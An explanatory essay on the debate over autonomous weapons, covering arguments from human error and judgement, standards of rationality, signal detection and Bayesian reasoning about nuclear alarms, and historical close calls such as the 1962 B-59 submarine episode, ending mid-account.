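# Human Rationality in Military Decisions and the Case for and against Autonomous Weapons

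## The argument from human error and the argument from human judgement

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lawyers, roboticists, philosophers and governments have argued since about 2009 over whether armed forces should use such weapons, and much of the debate concerns the people the weapons would replace. Soldiers misidentify targets, tire, panic and sometimes take revenge. Supporters of these weapons conclude that a machine that errs less should be allowed to decide. But people have also held their fire after judging an alarm or an order to be wrong, and opponents conclude from those cases that a human must decide.

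Neither supporters nor critics of autonomous weapons need to believe that people decide well in war. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the critics Schwarz and Renic (2025) say they know of no objection to these weapons that depends on humans in war being even mostly good. They argue that flawed people wrote the laws of war for flawed people, and that a machine does not fit into that arrangement just because it makes fewer mistakes.

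### Three decisions about force

Writers on both sides take their examples from three quite different decisions, often without marking the change.

In most wartime fighting, the soldier or pilot who fires chooses the target, within orders on when force is permitted and sometimes with a commander's approval. A firefight may allow only seconds to decide, while a planned air strike can follow days of preparation. The shooter relies on what they see through a sight or on a screen, along with radio reports and intelligence files. Software has begun to shorten the time spent on even planned decisions. Schwarz and Renic cite a figure of up to 80 targets signed off in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in work of the kind done with Project Maven, a US programme that nominates targets from large volumes of data.

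A ship's captain or an air-defence crew must judge whether something that seems to be approaching is an attack. The senior officer present usually decides, based on reports from people reading consoles. They typically have a few minutes, depending on the object's speed, and nearly all their information comes from instruments. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a hostile warplane and shot it down about seven minutes after it had taken off. Early-warning officers make the same kind of judgement with less authority. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm, was responsible for informing his superiors and could not launch anything himself.

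A state's top leadership decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can give the order; other nuclear powers have their own arrangements, some of them secret. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. Detecting the attack, assessing it and passing on orders use up part of that time, so a leader who wanted to launch before the first impact would have minutes to decide. (A leader willing to absorb the strike first, or one considering a first strike, has longer.) The leader does not see the evidence directly, but receives a summary of what satellites and radars have registered and how officers interpret it.

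These differences limit what evidence about one decision can prove about another. Soldiers choose targets many thousands of times in a war, so somebody could in principle count their errors, but no leader has ever ordered a nuclear launch on warning of an attack, so there are no launches to examine for errors. A targeting mistake might kill a family in a car, while a mistaken nuclear launch could kill a large part of the world's population. Even so, people use evidence about one kind of decision to argue about the other. Most autonomous weapons would have no connection to nuclear arsenals, yet Petrov's story comes up frequently in international debates about them, according to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*

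### Weapons, software and the law

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows one that Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used in 2013. The Phalanx, a gun mounted on warships to shoot down incoming missiles, fits it: after the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for, tracks and fires on targets by itself. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, or even much complexity. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, one of the main supporters of delegation, counts anti-tank mines and the Patriot air-defence missile among the autonomous systems that already exist. Campaigners for a ban usually mean a machine that moves through a populated area and picks out people to attack. Two people can therefore agree about which weapons armies have and still disagree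 about whether any of them are autonomous.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets or actions while a person formally decides. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the legal scholar Bo (2025) quotes a press report in which one source said that checking each marked person took about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was male. Bo points out that such software and an autonomous weapon can work the same way up to the moment of firing, since both match incoming data against a stored target profile. An army could turn some of these systems into autonomous weapons by removing the approval step.

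International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies whichever tool a force uses. Two of its rules dominate the debate.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. For example, an enemy soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target, but a farmer who sells vegetables to the barracks is not, nor is a soldier who has clearly surrendered.

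The rule of *proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A sniper on a roof is a lawful target, but flattening an occupied apartment block to kill him would normally break the rule. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of people killed does not settle whether an attack was lawful.

Scholars disagree about how much judgement these rules demand. Bo holds that both require evaluating context as well as recognising objects. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, a prominent recent defender of autonomous weapons, disagrees about distinction. His *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* argues that distinction depends mostly on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, and seldom on the target's private intentions. He accepts that some cases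 of civilians who may be joining the fighting need a human to judge them, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

### The argument from human error

Supporters of delegation rarely set their case out step by step. Written as premises, it runs:

1. Humans err often in combat and crisis.
2. Training cannot remove enough of the error.
3. Machines make, or will make, fewer wrongful attacks.
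4. Whatever causes less wrongful harm may decide.

If all four hold, machines may decide.

"Error" in premise 1 covers both honest mistakes, as when a tired gunner takes a pickup truck for a tank, and crimes, as when soldiers who have lost a friend shoot villagers. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, writes mainly about crimes and the emotions behind them. Heller gives more attention to mistakes, which he attributes to cognitive biases (systematic departures from a stated standard of correct reasoning), the body's limits and the conditions of combat. He also includes poor marksmanship, because a soldier who identifies the right target can still hit and kill a bystander.

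Premise 2 is needed because the obvious remedy for human error is better training. Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect normal people, even trained ones, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and calls human decision-making "almost impossible to debias" in situations like combat. One reason he gives is that no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death, and he regards fear as the chief cause of bad decisions under fire. A machine doesn't need training to cope with fear, and it can practise far more situations than a person, who has to eat and sleep.

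Arkin gives several reasons for premise 3. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It can carry better sensors, combine more sources of information in the time available, and act without anger. It also need not share the human habit of bending new information to fit existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes shooting.

Evidence that machines make fewer wrongful attacks than humans would support using them now, whereas a prediction that they will do so supports research and perhaps patience. Arkin expects success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-defined situations. Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state has to show this. He expects machines to meet this standard in the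 air and at sea well before they meet it in dense cities, where they may never do so.

Premise 4 is a moral claim, so data about soldiers or machines could not establish it. Heller calls his argument consequentialist, meaning that he judges the weapons by their results. He and Arkin are also prepared to strengthen "may" to "must". Arkin suggests that there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they came to spare more civilians than soldiers do. Heller finds a legal duty to use them in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians. Heyns, who opposed the weapons, conceded in 2013 that such an obligation could arise if machines could be made to comply better than people.

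### The argument from human judgement

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. Machines and rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Humans sometimes notice the failure and refrain.
3. Machines cannot.
4. The cost of losing that check is too high.

If these hold, a human must decide.

Premise 1 is based on the difference between testing and war. Developers measure a system's accuracy on a sample of data, and Bo argues that the result does not necessarily show how the system will behave in new circumstances, which arise constantly in armed conflict. Schwarz and Renic add that the samples are often small, artificial or of the wrong kind. The premise also applies to written rules, because an officer's instructions for responding to an alarm depend on somebody's guess about what alarms will look like.

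Premise 2 is modest because it says "sometimes". It requires only that people catch some failures that would otherwise go through, even if they make many errors themselves. Heyns described the abilities involved as judgement, common sense, a grasp of the larger picture and an understanding of other people's intentions, along with compassion. He said only that humans, though fallible, "at least might possess these qualities". Human Rights Watch (2012) similarly argued, in calling for a ban, that fully autonomous weapons would inherently lack the human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians.

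Some critics take premise 3 in a strong sense, as the word "inherently" shows. On this reading, no machine could ever recognise that its own instructions had stopped making sense. A weaker reading is that present machines do this badly, a claim that may need revising as the technology changes. Heller (2023) granted that autonomous weapons lacked common sense and the other qualities on Heyns's list, but denied that they would need them to obey the law as well as soldiers do.

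The requirements of premise 4 depend on which of the three decisions is at issue. To judge the effect of removing the human check on a battlefield, one can compare the number of wrongful attacks that soldiers would have stopped with the number they would have added. With nuclear weapons, a single unchecked false alarm might do more harm than all battlefield errors combined, so even a rare act of restraint could justify keeping a person in place.

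Some opponents reject delegation for a reason that does not depend on any of these premises. Heyns wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Philosophers call this kind of objection deontological because it concerns what people owe one another regardless of the results, so better performance by machines would not answer it.

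The facts behind the two arguments are compatible, because people can err often and still avert an occasional disaster. Their proponents disagree about whether machines could avert such disasters too, and about how to weigh a rare, very large loss against frequent smaller ones.

### How the debate developed

Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The New York Times in November 2008 that he was testing the hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans. He proposed a software design intended to achieve this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* the following year. The US Army Research Office paid for part of the research, which got as far as a prototype tested in simulation, and Arkin never claimed to have a weapon ready for use.

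Opponents of autonomous weapons were organising at about the same time. According to the blog Duck of Minerva, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against the weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and in April 2012 the campaign group Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban. Human Rights Watch followed on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report published jointly with a Harvard Law School clinic. The size and reputation of Human Rights Watch gave the demand much more weight. Two days after the report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued a directive restricting some classes of autonomous weapon.

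Diplomacy began in 2013. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April, Heyns asked states to adopt national moratoria in May, and 117 states agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. Arkin called a ban premature but supported a moratorium, so he and Heyns were then asking governments for much the same thing. By October 2022, seventy states had joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but they did not agree on the requirements for "meaningful human control", the phrase most proposals use for a sufficient degree of human involvement in each use of force.

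In a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, Heller shifted attention from what robots might do to what soldiers actually do, and argued that critics compare machines with an idealised human. The journal published two replies and Heller's answer in 2025. Bo argued that setting humans against machines is misleading because armies combine them, and doubted that anyone has the statistics on human targeting errors needed to compare the two. Schwarz and Renic called the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform humans "an article of faith", and denied that technical effectiveness is the right standard for killing. Heller replied that the question is empirical and that he would join the campaign for a ban if machines turned out to be unable to do better than humans.

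By then Ukraine and Russia were both using drones with autonomous functions, and according to press reports, AI selected targets for the American air strikes on Iran in 2026. In January of that year, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). They asked separately about software that supports lethal decisions and machines that apply lethal force on their own. Respondents did not oppose all military uses of AI, but in every country they supported fully autonomous lethal force the least of the six.

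## What it means for a decision about force to be reliably rational

Writers on war use at least five standards of rationality, and a decision can be rational by one standard and irrational by another. Anyone who calls soldiers or leaders irrational therefore has to say which standard they are using. Reliability is a separate requirement. It is how often a decision-maker decides correctly across a stated class of situations, such as every time a vehicle approaches a checkpoint in a given year, so a single success or blunder is poor evidence of it.

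### Five standards of rational choice

Economists mostly work with *expected utility*. The decision-maker puts a probability and a value on each possible result of an action, multiplies the two, adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a patrol can take a short road with a 2% chance of ambush, or a safe road that makes it an hour late. A leader who counts an ambush as 100 times as bad as the delay should take the safe road, because a 2% chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 1. If he counts it as only 30 times as bad, he should take the short road. The calculation works with any values and probabilities, however odd.

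A person who follows *Bayes' rule* revises the probability he assigns to a belief according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. A soldier who sees a man run from a market, and suspects him of planting a bomb, has to consider how often innocent people run from markets too. Someone can choose the option with the highest expected utility given his beliefs and still go wrong because he formed those beliefs badly.

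The economist Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that real people cannot do all these sums. He wanted a standard of rationality compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Under *bounded rationality*, a sensible person often stops looking after finding an option that is good enough. For example, a pilot short of fuel takes the first safe runway instead of comparing every airfield in range.

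The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further in defence of shortcuts. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe *ecological rationality* as a fit between the structures of the mind and the environment. A rule of thumb that ignores most of the available information can be rational where the ignored information adds little, and it can even outperform more complicated methods. *Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014) reports a comparison on 11 medical problems between two standard statistical methods and "fast and frugal trees", which are short lists of yes-or-no questions that can end in a verdict after any answer. The statistical methods did better when they could use all the data, but the trees did better when the methods had to learn from 15% of the cases and predict the rest. The result is relevant to armies because they also have few examples of the attacks they most fear.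 However, an enemy, unlike heart disease, changes its behaviour to deceive.

Soldiers seem to use simple heuristics of this kind. *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) describes one with three cues that predicted about 80% of British Army experts' infantry decisions. This is evidence of how the experts chose, but not of how well. Psychologists who agree on what a soldier did can still disagree about whether he made an error, because they judge such shortcuts by different standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Simon and Gigerenzer among those who change the standard to suit limited minds, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the study of cognitive biases, among those who keep the standard and find that people fall short of it.

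The fifth standard, which applies to states, comes from *How States Think*, by the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato. They defended it in *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange with their colleague Keren Yarhi-Milo. By this standard, leaders decide rationally if they rely on credible theories of how international politics works and settle on a policy through vigorous, uninhibited debate. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence. Mearsheimer and Rosato reject expected utility because they think nobody can work out the probabilities of events in international politics. Gluck (2023) replies in *What Makes a State Rational?* that some events are plainly more likely than others, and that the United States is right to worry more about terrorists than about a British landing in Massachusetts. However, ranking two dangers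 is easier than estimating the probability of one, and a leader who must act on an alarm needs something close to a numerical estimate.

### One decision under several standards

The American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 can pass one of these tests and fail others. Suppose President George W. Bush was almost certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be far worse than a war. Given those beliefs and values, invading could have had the highest expected utility.

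Mearsheimer and Rosato nevertheless call the decision irrational. They argue that it relied on discredited theories, including the theory that force can spread democracy, and that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down discussion of what would happen after Baghdad fell. Yarhi-Milo mentions a different failure, that Bush's advisers did not consider all the competing explanations for Saddam Hussein's refusal to let inspectors verify that he had no weapons programme. This amounts to a breach of Bayes' rule. If a ruler without weapons might also refuse, perhaps to look strong to his neighbours, the refusal was weaker evidence of a programme than the advisers thought.

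Yarhi-Milo also thinks the Bush administration did debate the war and did have a clear theory, so she applies the same test as Mearsheimer and Rosato and reaches a different result. They consider Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rational. She disagrees, pointing to the televised meeting days before the invasion at which every member of Vladimir Putin's Security Council agreed with him. According to Gluck, leaders who start with the same theory can pass the test without any debate, so an outsider would struggle to tell real agreement from fear.

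The list of credible theories is also a problem. Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality* notes that the authors exclude both the racial theories of a century ago and nuclear coercion theory, which concerns using nuclear threats to extract concessions. A leader who acted on an idea that many scholars still take seriously could therefore count as irrational.

The test is of little use for the decisions that armies might delegate to machines, whatever its merits for grand strategy. A gunner cannot hold a debate, and a president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning barely can. Expected utility and Bayes' rule are more useful because they apply equally to a person and a machine. Simon's and Gigerenzer's standards add the requirement that a method work in the time available.

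### Rational, lawful, moral or lucky

A rational decision may be illegal. As Gluck explains, Mearsheimer and Rosato count a state's goals as rational if it puts its own survival first, and they expect such a state to break even laws it is deeply committed to if it thinks this will help it survive. An empty enemy supply truck is a lawful target, but a battery commander would be foolish to fire his last missile at it and leave his own troops undefended.

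A rational decision can also be immoral. A militia leader who wants to drive the inhabitants out of a valley may plan his massacres very efficiently, and nothing in the expected-utility calculation rules them out. The argument from human error depends on machines making fewer wrongful attacks than humans do. But a machine could maximise expected utility perfectly and still make many if its designers had put too low a value on civilian lives.

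Results depend partly on luck, so a decision's quality can't be judged by its result alone. A guard who lets a van through because he has good reason to think it harmless has decided soundly, even if it turns out to carry a bomb. Happening to kill a bomber would not make it rational for a guard to fire at a van because he dislikes the driver's face. Mearsheimer and Rosato judge leaders by how they decided, so they class Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor as rational although it led to a ruinous defeat.

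A case from 1983 shows how hard it can be to separate judgement from luck. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, the American general Leonard Perroots chose not to raise his own side's alert level in response to Soviet military preparations. A later official review, quoted in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), found that he "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". The good result doesn't show whether his instinct drew on long experience, in which case Gigerenzer might call it rational, or whether he guessed right.

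Luck tends to even out over many decisions, so a guard unit's results over thousands of vehicles are evidence about its judgement. Nuclear warnings don't provide a comparable record, because none has ever been followed by an attack. An officer who had dismissed every warning without reading it would have been right every time, so a perfect record of ignoring false alarms shows very little about whether the same people would recognise a real one.

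### Sensitivity and the threshold for acting

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. *Sensitivity* (d′, or "d-prime") is how well a decision-maker can tell a threat from a non-threat. The *threshold*, or response criterion, is how much evidence the decision-maker requires before acting. A false alarm means acting when there is no threat, and a miss means failing to act when there is one.

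Take an invented checkpoint where 1,000 vehicles arrive, 10 of them driven by attackers. The guard gives each vehicle a suspicion score. Civilian vehicles score 0 on average and attackers score 2, but both groups vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2. Because the curves overlap, some nervous or confused civilians look more suspicious than some calm attackers. The guard fires on every vehicle that scores above his threshold, with these expected results:

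| Score needed to fire | Civilian vehicles attacked | Attackers missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157.1 | 1.6 | 158.7 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Never fires | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each time the guard becomes more cautious about firing, he fires on fewer civilians but lets more attackers through, with no change in his eyesight or judgement. If only the total number of errors counts, he does almost as well as he can by never firing. He would then be right about 99% of the vehicles but would stop no bombs.

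To choose between thresholds, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 stops about 3.4 more attackers and puts about 135 more civilian vehicles under fire, so it makes sense only for someone who considers one missed attacker worse than about 39 attacks on civilian vehicles. The general rule follows from expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The decision-maker should act at any probability above 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but should wait for 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

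The people who make the decision may not weigh these errors as their superiors do. Keller and colleagues describe a hospital in Michigan where doctors sent about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit. The doctors were more likely to be sued for treating too little than too much, while the hospital had to deal with the expense and extra infections from overtreatment. Similarly, guards at a checkpoint risk their own lives if they miss an attacker, but risk other people's lives if they mistake a civilian family for attackers.

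The same paper covers real checkpoints and similar encounters in Afghanistan. NATO soldiers relied almost entirely on whether an approaching vehicle slowed down or stopped when they signalled, and they used increasing force until it did so or they had destroyed it. The records from 2004 to 2009 contain 1,060 incidents, with 204 civilian casualties and seven suicide attacks, none of which the soldiers managed to repel. Simon might have approved of the rule, since a frightened person can apply it within seconds. It looks worse by Gigerenzer's standard, because a civilian may fail to notice a signal and a bomber may obey one until he is close. (The records cannot show how many bombers turned back when they saw soldiers, so they don't prove that the rule was useless.)

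Keller and colleagues use the problem to show how to design better rules. Their decision trees use three cues: whether the driver is alone, whether the vehicle is moving fast, and whether there is other information about a threat. Commanders can keep the same questions in the same order and change only which answers lead soldiers to classify a vehicle as hostile. This changes the threshold for that classification but not the soldiers' ability to tell attackers from civilians, and the people responsible for the policy choose the threshold openly.

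The distinction between threshold and sensitivity also applies to claims made for machines. Arkin's point that a robot need not protect itself, and can therefore wait when it is unsure, is about the threshold. Losing a robot is less serious than losing a guard, so the robot can use a higher threshold, at least when nobody is standing behind it. His point about better sensors is about sensitivity. If better sensors raised d′ at the invented checkpoint from 2 to 3, a guard with a threshold of 2 would attack the same 22.5 civilian vehicles but miss 1.6 attackers instead of five. If a machine kills fewer civilians than soldiers do in a trial, we also need to know how many attackers each missed before concluding that the machine discriminates better, because ordering the soldiers to fire less could also have reduced civilian deaths.

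Unal and colleagues distinguish two patterns of error. Bias pushes judgements consistently in one direction, while noise is random variation, as when two judges pass very different sentences for the same crime. A guard who is biased towards seeing threats behaves as if he had a lower threshold, and a correction might raise it again. Noise makes attackers and civilians harder to tell apart, so it reduces sensitivity, and changing the threshold cannot make up for that.

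### What an alarm means

A hypothetical warning system detects 99% of nuclear attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, or about once in three years. When the alarm sounds, the leader needs to know the chance that there is an attack. This is easy to confuse with the 99% figure, which is the chance that the alarm sounds if there is an attack.

To get it he needs a *prior*, the probability he would have given to an attack that day before the alarm. Bayes' rule then gives:

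Probability of attack after an alarm = (0.99 × prior) / (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))

In a quiet period, the chance of an attack on any given day might be 1 in 1,000,000. In a million such days there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack would therefore be about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

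Now suppose that two nuclear powers are close to war and the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000. In a million days like this, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and raise 999 false alarms. The probability of an attack after an alarm is now about 50%, which is about 500 times higher than before, even though the equipment and the alarm are the same.

In the quiet period, even a system that caught every attack would leave the probability that an alarm signals a real attack at about 0.1%. Cutting false alarms to 1 day in 100,000 would raise it to about 9%. If a second, independent system as good as the original also sounded an alarm, the probability would rise to just under 50%. But if the same fault can set off both systems, the second alarm may add almost nothing.

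In a tense period, then, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure because nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear power. Leaders have to infer it from the political situation, and fear can inflate it. In the early 1980s the Soviet leadership expected a surprise attack and set up an intelligence programme, Operation RYaN, to detect preparations for one. According to Unal and colleagues, KGB officers in Britain had to report whether the government was seeking more donated blood. A leader who mistakes an ordinary blood drive for a war preparation starts with too high a prior, and can then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the next alarm and still get a badly wrong answer.

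Tension may also cause more false alarms, since forces are moving and crews are nervous. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose to 1 day in 100 during the crisis, the probability after an alarm would be about 9%, well below 50%. A leader who adjusted the prior for the crisis but kept the peacetime false-alarm rate would overestimate that probability several times over.

Even a correct 50% estimate would not justify a launch by itself. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Failing to launch on a real warning would mean losing some weapons on the ground, but a country with missiles on hidden submarines could still retaliate. A leader who thought the mistaken launch nine times as bad as the delay would need to be more than 90% sure that the attack was real. If no airliner could be in the way, a ship's captain facing what looks like an incoming missile can reasonably let an automatic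 gun fire at a much lower probability, because a false alarm would only waste some ammunition.

### Harrington and Downer on nuclear strategy

The alarm example assumes that a leader might miscalculate. In *Homo Atomicus*, Harrington and Downer doubt that research on such mistakes has much to offer nuclear strategists. Economists used to assume in their models that people were perfectly rational. Behavioural economists showed that people depart from this ideal in consistent directions, which allowed others to correct the models. Harrington and Downer think the same correction will mostly fail in nuclear strategy, because strategists assume rationality for different reasons than economists did.

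Theorists might assume that decision-makers are rational for any of four reasons. They may want to work out what leaders should do. They may think that people behave rationally in special circumstances, when goals are clear, stakes are high and experts are available. They may rely on selection, as when badly run shops go bankrupt and leave mostly sensible ones behind. Or they may be interested only in averages and expect individual errors to cancel out.

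Behavioural economics has usefully shown that people's errors often don't cancel out on average. Harrington and Downer argue that strategists cannot rely on averages anyway, because one decision by a president, or by a middle-ranking officer such as Petrov, could decide the fate of civilisation. Nor can strategists rely on selection to weed out poor decision-makers, since failure would mean annihilation. The remaining justifications for assuming rationality are advice and special circumstances. If a model is meant as advice, they argue, evidence that people choose badly does not change the best choice. Where the stakes are clear and leaders are well advised, they expect few unthinking errors.

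Another argument is that attributing a person's biases to a state is a category mistake, because psychologists study individual brains and a state does not have one. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this kind of mistake with a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the University is.

The argument about advice is fairly strong, since the probability of an attack in the quiet-period example is 0.1% however badly people guess it. But Simon's objection applies here too, because advice is poor if a frightened person cannot follow it in five minutes, and psychologists can help identify such advice. Harrington and Downer partly concede this by allowing that psychology might show where leaders most need guidance.

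Their case for special circumstances is much weaker when it comes to alarms. They write that nobody makes the most fateful nuclear decisions "without due consideration", and they quote the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who asked how leaders could miscalculate when only an idiot could fail to grasp what nuclear weapons do. But while governments can spend years considering which missiles to build, a leader has only minutes to respond to a warning. Knowing exactly what a warhead does to a city doesn't help the leader decide whether the object on the screen is a warhead. High stakes motivate people to think carefully but don't provide the time or information they need. Unal and colleagues hold that people in a crisis tend to fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling.

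The importance of single decisions also counts against the conclusion, because when everything depends on one officer, nobody else's opposite error will cancel his. A finding about the average person cannot predict what that officer will do on one night, but someone designing a warning procedure only needs to know which mistakes are likely enough to guard against.

Officials usually decide in groups, so the claim about states can be partly tested. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, reports three large experiments in which groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict. Yarhi-Milo notes that the participants were online respondents. Mearsheimer and Rosato argue more generally that people answering questions for a small reward take less care than leaders with lives at stake. The experiments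 are therefore weak evidence about real cabinets, but they count against assuming that a group will cancel out its members' errors. Where a president alone can order a launch, there may be no group decision.

Harrington and Downer say that neither of their arguments is definitive, and they recommend studying how biases operate inside the bureaucracies that pass warnings upwards. Their case is strongest for slow peacetime planning and weakest for warnings that must be answered within minutes. Even where it succeeds, it shows only that psychological findings are of limited use in strategists' models, and officers and leaders could still make many mistakes.

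## Nuclear false alarms and close calls

No leader has had to decide how to respond to a warning of a real nuclear attack, so the nearest evidence comes from close calls, events that could have led to nuclear use or mass death but did not. Five are especially well known. In 1962, a Soviet submarine captain harassed by American ships apparently ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. American computers falsely showed Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980. A Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American attack in September 1983, and in January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile. Much of what people repeat about these events comes from participants speaking decades later, and some of it is wrong.

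### Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. When President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba, the navy received instructions to make Soviet submarines surface by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. Washington sent Moscow a description of this signal, but it may not have reached the crews. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that submarine B-59 received the description by radio. According to the National Security Archive (2012), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never received it.

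On 27 October American aircraft and destroyers cornered B-59. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature in the compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. American deck logs record the practice depth charges and the submarine's surfacing that evening, but not what the captain, Valentin Savitsky, said to his officers. Historians depend on memories for that.

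The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says that after an unusually strong explosion Savitsky lost his temper, ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, and shouted that war might already have started above them. Savitsky then controlled his anger and consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was travelling on B-59. Orlov does not say what each man argued, only that Savitsky decided to surface.

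In an account included in a later National Security Archive collection (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the crisis came after Savitsky's submarine surfaced. According to Ketov, Savitsky and Arkhipov had climbed the conning tower when American aircraft and ships closed in. Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

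Ketov was not on board. Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, two officers who were on board, also say that Savitsky called for the torpedo, though neither witnessed the exchange on the tower. Peace News, summarising the historian Serhii Plokhy's use of their memories, reports that Savitsky gave the order twice, once under water and once after surfacing. If so, Orlov and Ketov could both be right. Gary Slaughter, an American signaller, recalled that an aircraft dropped blinding flares to take photographs and that his captain then had him flash an apology to the submarine.

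Arkhipov's only known public statement on the matter dates from a Moscow conference in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that an aircraft's searchlights blinded the commander, who was physically unable to give orders, and that once the commander could see again it "became clear" that the plane was firing past the boat. Drent doubts that there was any gunfire, because the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns. Arkhipov adds that the commander might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them. He does not mention the nuclear torpedo or any action of his own. His silence is weak evidence against the other accounts, since he began by denouncing the newspaper article that had revealed the story, calling it an attack on the Soviet armed forces.

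There are better reasons for caution. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. They also report that the captain of a second submarine, B-130, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. He told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it "because we would go up with it if we did". An order to ready the weapon could therefore be bluster. Orlov himself thought exhausted men and failing machinery made an accident a greater danger than a deliberate shot.

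It is also unclear who could authorise a shot. The Russian journalist who published Orlov's story wrote that only the defence minister could, while the National Security Archive reports that captains were told orally to fire if an American attack holed the hull. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the agreement of both Arkhipov and the political officer. In a popular version, told by Arms Control Wonk (2010), two officers voted to fire and Arkhipov voted against. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote.

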